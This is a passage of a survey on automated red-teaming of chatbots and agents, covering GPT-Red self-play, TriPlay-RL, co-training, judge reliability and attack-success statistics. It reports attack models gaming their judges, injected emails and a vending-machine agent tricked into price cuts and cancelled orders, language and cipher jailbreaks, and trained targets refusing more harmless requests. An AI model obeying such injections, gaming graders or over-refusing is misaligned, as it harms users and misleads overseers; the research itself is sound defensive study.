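Attacker models can still exploit the judge when it is replaced with ordinary code. In GPT-Red's research programme, Wallace and colleagues used code to check whether a target had obeyed rules such as a ban on symbols. An attacker model asked for an answer in Chinese, and the check counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. The researchers say their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

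A target in training can exploit the judge too. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their target no reward if it answered an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because that could fool the judge without making the answer safer. Separate code gave the red-team model no credit when its message looked like an answer to the harmful request, which was a common error in longer conversations.

### Self-play in GPT-Red

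If the target never changes, the red-team model can keep exploiting the same weakness. In self-play, the target trains at the same time and learns to resist its attacks, so an attack that used to work may stop earning reward. OpenAI used this method for GPT-Red.

Most of the paper concerns prompt injection. Suppose an agent is summarising a user's inbox and the attacker wants it to tell everyone that a meeting is cancelled. One round of training goes as follows:

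1. The system picks a task, here the inbox summary, and a target model to carry it out.
2. It chooses what the attacker may change, such as the text of one email, and gives the attacker its goal and some background, typically the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts emails and tries them on the target. It can see how the target responds and revise its draft before submitting a final version. The trial runs don't count towards training.
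4. Automatic checks examine the final email. If it breaks the rules, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. The system puts the email in the inbox and lets the target continue from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the target announces the cancellation. The target earns one for resisting the instruction and finishing the summary.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The target's reward depends partly on the summary because an agent could otherwise avoid attacks by refusing to read email. The attacker can use trial runs to find out what works on a particular target before committing to an attack, which makes it less dependent on a single trick.

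In preliminary runs with one target, the attacker still often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues had more success with many targets that resisted different kinds of attack. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't work on those models, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target instead of finding one trick that worked on all of them. Because the nine models didn't change during that run, the adaptation must have come from the variety of targets, not from self-play.

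Training the target as well as the attacker also helped. The researchers report, without figures, that when they trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the model it had practised on and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, where both models were trained, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the target, so the attacker wasn't forgetting its earlier skills. Its success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist a tactic, then recovered as the attacker found another. Targets trained in self-play also became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could revise its attacks.

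These comparisons come from smaller experiments with a different attacker, an internal model trained to be helpful without safety restrictions. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and practised against GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep its general abilities. The run used about as much computing power as the main reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, so no outside group could easily repeat it. The smaller experiments don't show how much each part of the method contributed at that scale.

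### GPT-Red's conversations

In its conversational tasks, GPT-Red starts from an ordinary exchange, such as one about a quarrel over a hedge, and tries to steer it towards a request that a chatbot should refuse. Some attacks use one message and others build up over several turns.

Unlike the reward for prompt injection, this reward comes from a rubric that measures how close the target's answer is to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is rewarded for raising this score, and the target is rewarded for lowering it by refusing or answering safely. The score can give credit for partial progress, whereas a code check on whether the target revealed a secret number gives only a yes or no. But the score also depends on a judge's assessment of how harmful an answer is, which gives the attacker more room to exploit mistakes. OpenAI therefore filters out attacks that are implausible or in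 which the attacker supplies the harmful content itself.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on these requests, and on attacks over several turns, than on prompt injection. The collapse with a single target and the gains from self-play may well apply to conversations, but the experiments on both used instruction-following and injection tasks. The reward for lowering harm also doesn't by itself discourage a target from refusing too much. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resists injection much better than its predecessors, but that doesn't show how it treats harmless requests that sound dangerous.

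### Training the judge as well

The judge can also become less accurate as the attacker and target change. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker, target and judge in turn. In each experiment, all three started as copies of the same Qwen3 model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters.

The attacker rewrites basic harmful requests using nine known techniques. It is rewarded for succeeding against several targets and for keeping the original meaning. It loses reward when an attack resembles earlier successful ones, a penalty that Tan and colleagues adapted from Hong and colleagues. The target receives −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe answer that helps. If someone asks for a rude note to a neighbour, offering to write a polite one scores higher than refusing. Several other models classify each answer into one of these three categories,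 and the judge trains on the majority label.

Tan and colleagues also trained one attacker without the similarity penalty, one without the training loop for the target and judge, and one without either. They measured each attacker's variety and its success against two Llama-based models, one weakly protected and one more resistant.

| Attacker's training | Variety of attacks | Success, weakly protected model | Success, more resistant model |
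|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The loop increased variety far more than the penalty did. The attacker trained without either lost almost all variety, yet it was the best at attacking the weaker model. Someone who tested only on that model would have picked the worst attacker for finding new failures. This matches OpenAI's finding that attackers trained alone carry over poorly, and unlike OpenAI, Tan and colleagues give figures. But even their best attacker seldom succeeded against the more resistant model. Removing the loop also stopped the judge's training, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the changing target.

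The targets became safer. The largest target's share of harmful answers fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, a set of tests based on regulations and company policies, and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. Its scores in mathematics, science and programming hardly changed.

The smaller judges remained inaccurate. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter judge and from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion one, while the largest went from 97% to 98.2%. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers kept only examples on which two labelling methods agreed. A judge that mislabels more than a third of these answers gives the attacker many chances to earn undeserved rewards.

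Tan and colleagues didn't test whether the targets refused harmless requests more often. Rewarding help more than refusal should discourage this, but every training request began as a harmful one, so the target wasn't trained to recognise harmless requests. The reasoning tests wouldn't reveal the problem, since few chatbots would mistake a mathematics question for an attack.

### Did safer targets refuse more harmless requests?

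Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this, first training only the attacker, on single messages and then on conversations of up to three turns. Each message received one reward for the reply it drew and another for its own quality. In conversations, the quality score also covered how well the messages built on one another, so a harmless opening question could receive some reward. After training, a 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 91% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, its training target, up from 60%. Its success rate was 82% to 88.5% against three models it hadn't trained against.

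Models that had merely lost their safety training were much weaker attackers, so being willing to write attacks evidently isn't enough to make a model good at it. The best of them reached 55%, and several stayed below 20%.

In co-training, the attacker and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 target took turns training for ten steps at a time. Half of the target's training requests were harmful and half were harmless. It earned rewards for resisting the harmful ones and for giving relevant, detailed answers to the harmless ones, so it would have missed half the possible reward by refusing everything.

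The target learns nothing from GRPO when it resists every attack in a group, which is more likely with an untrained attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore started co-training with an attacker that could already succeed. When they started with an untrained one, the target's failure rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, was 32.1%, compared with 21.8% with the capable one. But results varied too widely across the three training runs for that difference to be strong evidence.

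The next table compares the target model before training with four trained versions. Two of these were trained with earlier methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and target, while AdvGame trains two models on pairs of better and worse answers. WildJailbreak and XSTest also contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts.

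| Target | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
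| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

All four targets gave fewer harmful replies after training, but each also refused more harmless requests on at least one test. Training against the larger attacker made the target safer than training against the smaller one, but it also raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless requests from 0.8% before training to 11.2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say compliance with harmless requests remained high, which is fair for XSTest but overstated for WildJailbreak. AdvGame's target was the safest overall, but it refused almost one in five of XSTest's harmless requests.

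The researchers suggest that mode collapse may explain the high failure rate on DAN, since an attacker that keeps presenting requests as fiction gives the target little practice with anything else. They stopped training once the attacker's success levelled off, because further practice risked overfitting the target to the attacker's few remaining tricks.

The attackers had learned to hold conversations, but the trained targets in the table practised only against single messages. The safety tests also used single messages, so the results don't show whether these targets would resist a user who discusses a neighbour's lawn for three turns before asking for the rude note.

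## How is a target system tested, and what do the results show?

When a shop tests its support bot for improper refunds, the result depends on several choices the shop must make before the red-team model writes its first message.

### A test from start to finish

The shop first lists the harms it cares about and defines each one. "Promises a refund without a receipt" is a usable criterion, while "behaves badly" leaves the judge to decide what counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat such criteria as one part of a threat model. The rest covers the range of requests an attacker might make and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and what it can see of the target.

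Say the shop chooses 200 goals and allows three attempts at each, with up to five turns per attempt. The red-team model then holds 600 conversations with the bot. The shop records every message and every turn on which the red-team model refuses to write one.

The judge marks 90 conversations as successful attacks. Staff read all 90 and confirm 72. They also read 100 of the 510 conversations that the judge marked safe and find two real failures, which suggests about ten among all 510. The best estimate is therefore 82 failures, or about 14% of conversations. The judge's figure of 15% is close only because its false alarms and misses partly cancel out.

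Reading the conversations can also reveal mistakes in the test. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, recorded a success rate of zero on some goals. They found that the model preparing the attack instructions had altered those goals, so the detector was checking for a different result from the one the attacks were meant to produce. A developer who saw only the success rate might have taken it as evidence of safety.

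The shop can repair the bot by training it further, as Zhang and colleagues did with BAD+, or by changing the system around it. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o restate each request in plain English, and the system blocked the original if GPT-4o would refuse the plain version. On two kinds of attack that hid requests in images, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 13% to 17%. A competing guardrail stopped almost as many attacks but refused 42% of the harmless requests.

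The retest therefore has to include harmless requests. It also needs new attacks, because the bot may learn to resist the 72 known conversations without resisting similar ones. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training.

### Fixed conversations and live ones

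A tester can replay a conversation written in advance or let the red-team model respond to the target. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls a test static if the target's replies don't affect later turns and interactive if they do.

Replaying recorded conversations takes little compute and gives every target the same test. But as with SafeMT, the replayed history can contain cooperative replies that the target would never have written, which may make the target look weaker than it is. A history full of refusals could make a weak target look strong. Replaying only the user's messages avoids this, but those messages were written in response to another model's answers.

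*TurnFlow* (2026) measured the effect of both kinds of replay in a benchmark of how well assistants keep track of a user's situation. The researchers paired models that had passed a live test with models that had failed it. They then gave each model either the user messages from the other's conversation or the whole conversation up to the final reply. The verdict on the tested model tended to move towards the other model's original verdict, whether that was a pass or a fail.

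Some of these changes would happen by chance, since a model can fail once and pass the next time. So the researchers also replayed conversations from a model's own earlier runs. Verdicts changed less often in those controls, so the borrowed history must also have had an effect. The same problem affects the shop's retest, because a saved conversation contains the old bot's replies or messages written in response to them.

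Fixed tests also become outdated. Huang and colleagues found few or no failures with fixed tests from existing conversational benchmarks, but red-team models trained on a target's live replies found many after a few thousand queries. On average, the trained models succeeded 45% of the time at making a chatbot take back a correct answer, 19% at making it mishandle information from earlier in the conversation, and 77% at jailbreaking it.

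However, live testing makes it harder to compare targets. If the red-team model trains separately against each target, one may look safer only because the red-team model's training against it went badly. A developer can use live attacks to find new failures and a fixed set of prompts to check that old ones haven't returned, but a good score on the fixed set doesn't prove that the target is safe.

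### How the number of attempts changes the success rate

If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With fifty attempts, it is about 92%. Two papers could therefore correctly report 5% and 40% for the same attack on the same chatbot, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within ten attempts.

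The formula assumes that every goal is equally difficult. Suppose attempts succeed half the time on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 5%, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds on only about 10% of the goals. A reader who knows only one paper's single-attempt average therefore can't calculate its ten-attempt rate to compare with another paper's.

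Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful prompts by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The average success rate for one attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose. Two temperature settings could therefore seem equally safe after one attempt but differ considerably after ten.

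Attempts also aren't always independent. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that could see the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts. The formula can give too low an estimate for an attacker that learns from earlier attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken the misuse of these rates to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. More patients wouldn't make that comparison fair. Judging errors can cause a similar problem. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies 20% of the time. The judge catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's safe replies and 15% of the second's, because the second discusses the subject while declining to help. The measured rates are then 24% and 32%, and longer testing won't close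 the gap.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of multi-turn attacks changed substantially when they controlled the turns, retries and judges. Some papers now clearly state their limits on turns and attempts. For example, *Not All Turns Matter* gave each conversational method one attempt of at most five turns and let the single-message methods query the target about as many times.

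### Does the conversation itself help the attacker?

An attack may succeed more often over several turns simply because it gets more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success on 35% of requests with one message and 86% within five turns, and attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt and build up gradually. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed about 88% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower because some requests are harder than others. Without a comparison to repeated single-message attempts, *AutoAdv* can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra tries.

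*MultiBreak* (2026) avoids this problem by allowing one attempt, whether the attack is a conversation or a single message. For the same harmful goals, conversations succeeded more often than single messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, a separate attack generator wrote the single messages, so the gap may partly reflect how good that generator was.

Broomfield and colleagues wrote disguised harmful requests and tested the same content in two formats, as a single message and spread across several user turns, on eight models released by 2024. Averaged over the models, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%.

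That difference is small overall but much larger for some models. In a breakdown of five of the models, with the attacker asking for answers in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil, a single message did better than several in 11 of the 15 comparisons. When the attacker asked GPT-4 to answer in Welsh, the success rate was 58% with one message and 4% with several, a difference far too large to be mostly chance. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. Those percentages would fit as few as 12 successful attacks, five of one type and one of the other, so the Opus result may be largely chance.

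Splitting up a request can therefore help or hinder an attack, and a safe reply to one form doesn't guarantee a safe reply to the other. This experiment used scripted user messages, so it doesn't measure what an attacker gains by adapting to each reply.

Owiredu-Ashley tested an adaptive red-team model on three newer targets: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five goals against each target, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal, and every turn was scored. It succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations (27%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 52%), so the experiment can't rank the three targets.

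Three of the four successful attacks worked in the first round, so they did not depend on earlier conversation. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first but complied after the attacker reframed the request. In the other 11 conversations, the targets were consistently refusing by rounds six to ten, so there was no sign that persistence gradually made them more likely to comply.

The average scores exaggerate this trend, because conversations ended when an attack succeeded, which left only failing attacks in the later rounds. But scores also fell within the failing conversations. The targets may have become more cautious, or the attacker may have become weaker, since it had trained mainly on single messages and had already strayed from its task in longer trial runs. Testing a second attacker trained on conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

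The attacker also refused to write three of its messages to Gemini. This affected only about 7% of the rounds, since the reported average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations comes to 41. Owiredu-Ashley describes the refusals as 3 of 10 possible turns, which would make Gemini's resistance very doubtful.

### When judges disagree

The same three models also served as judges in Owiredu-Ashley's experiment. Each judge scored every reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (complete, usable answer), and an attack succeeded if at least two judges gave it 4 or more. All three agreed on the four successes. They disagreed mostly about whether to give a refusal a 1 or a 2, which depends on whether the reply acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative.

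This disagreement doesn't affect the success rate, since both scores count as failures. It does affect the turn-by-turn curves, the main purpose of the experiment, because a change from 2 to 1 may come from the judge instead of the target. Owiredu-Ashley also reports that in several other rounds, relying on one judge could have changed the verdict.

The judges saw the attacker's goal and the latest reply, but none of the earlier conversation. They could recognise a complete phishing email, but couldn't tell whether "Yes, that's fine" granted an improper refund. Adding more judges wouldn't solve this unless they saw the earlier conversation.

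### Unfamiliar goals and targets

A developer needs a red-team model that can test for harms it was not trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B to do this. For each goal, written in ordinary language, a larger model produced specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging replies. They then used reinforcement learning to train the red-team model to write single-message attacks that succeeded under the rubric.

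The best model succeeded 85% of the time on goals from its training, compared with 33.89% for untrained Qwen3-8B with the same instructions. On goals it had never seen, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model, so its advantage shrank from about 51 percentage points to 8.5. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. But 29.35% is the fairer estimate of what a developer would get, because the researchers had chosen the first version using separate validation data.

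A language model used the rubrics to judge attempts at the familiar goals, while garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, judged attempts at the unseen ones, mostly with fixed rules. Part of the drop may come from garak's detectors missing successes that took an unexpected form. One advantage of changing judges is that the red-team model couldn't have learned to exploit garak's detectors, since it never trained on them.

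For some goals not used in training, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined, apparently because the attacking model was becoming too specialised in the ones it was trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attacks on only two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, so their results don't show whether the skill carries over to a leading commercial system.

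GPT-Red generalized better to new settings, but its tests concern prompt injection. In one test, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over \$100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. In ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept making progress.

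Wallace and colleagues also used GPT-Red to test GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The figure below for direct prompt injections comes from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* gives another figure for GPT-Red's strongest attacks. Over 90% of those attacks had worked on an older GPT-5.

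| Test of GPT-5.6 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | None, after a manual check |

All of these figures are accurate, but the highest rates come from attacks that OpenAI had selected partly for their strength, so they overstate the risk from a typical attack. The result of under 4% is for the model alone. A finished product has additional protections, which should stop some of the remaining attacks.

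GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red, so its low figures against GPT-Red are weaker evidence than resisting an unfamiliar attacker would be. The human attacks are a more independent check, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and so couldn't adapt them to it. None of these tests measures how often GPT-5.6 would give a harmful answer at the end of a friendly five-turn conversation, and GPT-Red had less training on that kind of attack.

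### Are people still better at this?

In 2024, people clearly outperformed automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to attack Llama 3 8B with four different defences, using 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked separately on each request, and each had 30 minutes. Reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the claimed successes.

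People succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on which of the four defences they faced. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. People still did better by 20 to 65 percentage points. For the fourth defence, Cygnet, they used its developers' test results, in which every automated attack had failed. People succeeded against Cygnet on 70% of the requests, a higher rate than against another defence that had done slightly worse against automated attacks. A developer who chose the defence with the best automated score could therefore have chosen one that was weaker against people.

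The human testers could hold conversations, while all six automated attacks used single messages, so the study can't separate the advantage of being human from that of having several turns. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated conversational attack, because its code wasn't available. They advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates.

Red-team models can now hold conversations too. DialTree had a 71% success rate on Claude 4 Sonnet, which would have been hard to predict from the automated results of 2024. GPT-Red has overtaken people at prompt injection. OpenAI reports that in scenarios from the 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and human red-teamers in 13%.

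Much of that lead may come from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't try. Both sides received the scenarios in the competition, so it didn't test their ability to think of new ones. Neither comparison gave people and a trained conversational red-team model the same harmful requests, target and time, so it remains unclear which would find more failures in a current chatbot.

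Cost is a strong reason to use both people and automated systems. One 30-minute attempt at each of the 240 requests would take a person 120 hours, and the developer would have to pay for that time again after every repair. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* recommends that people help identify different problems while automated systems generate examples and attacks on a larger scale. For example, a shop employee who knows how customers argue could suggest a new excuse, and the red-team model could try it in thousands of conversations.

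### Should developers release their red-team models?

Attackers as well as developers can use a model that finds a chatbot's weaknesses. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that, on balance, access to such tools helps developers build safer systems. Broomfield and colleagues say their attacks give an attacker little extra power because people can already find jailbreaks and models without safety training. They also say that researchers should fix these weaknesses while language models can't yet cause extreme harm on their own. That is a good reason to do the research early, but it becomes a weaker defence of publishing attacks as models grow more capable.

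Researchers differ on what they are willing to release. Li and colleagues published 537 successful human conversations after removing sensitive and export-controlled material. The developers of Jailbreak-R1, a red-team model that writes single messages, released the trained model, so *Not All Turns Matter* could use it for comparison.

Owiredu-Ashley withholds the attack prompts and two of the five goals, but lists the red-team model among the released tools. This seems inconsistent, because anyone who can run the model can have it write new prompts. Withholding the original prompts mainly stops people without the hardware or skill to run the model from copying them.

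OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that attackers can't get hold of its abilities. As a result, outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's tests or use GPT-Red to check another company's chatbot. OpenAI did tell the vending machine's developer about the weaknesses GPT-Red found.

Keeping GPT-Red private probably protects the public more than keeping a small red-team model private would. An attacker could train an 8-billion-parameter model from public methods and data, so withholding a finished copy would delay them by little more than the training time. Few attackers could afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale. OpenAI could still let outsiders submit a system for GPT-Red to attack and receive the results, which would allow some independent checking without releasing the model.
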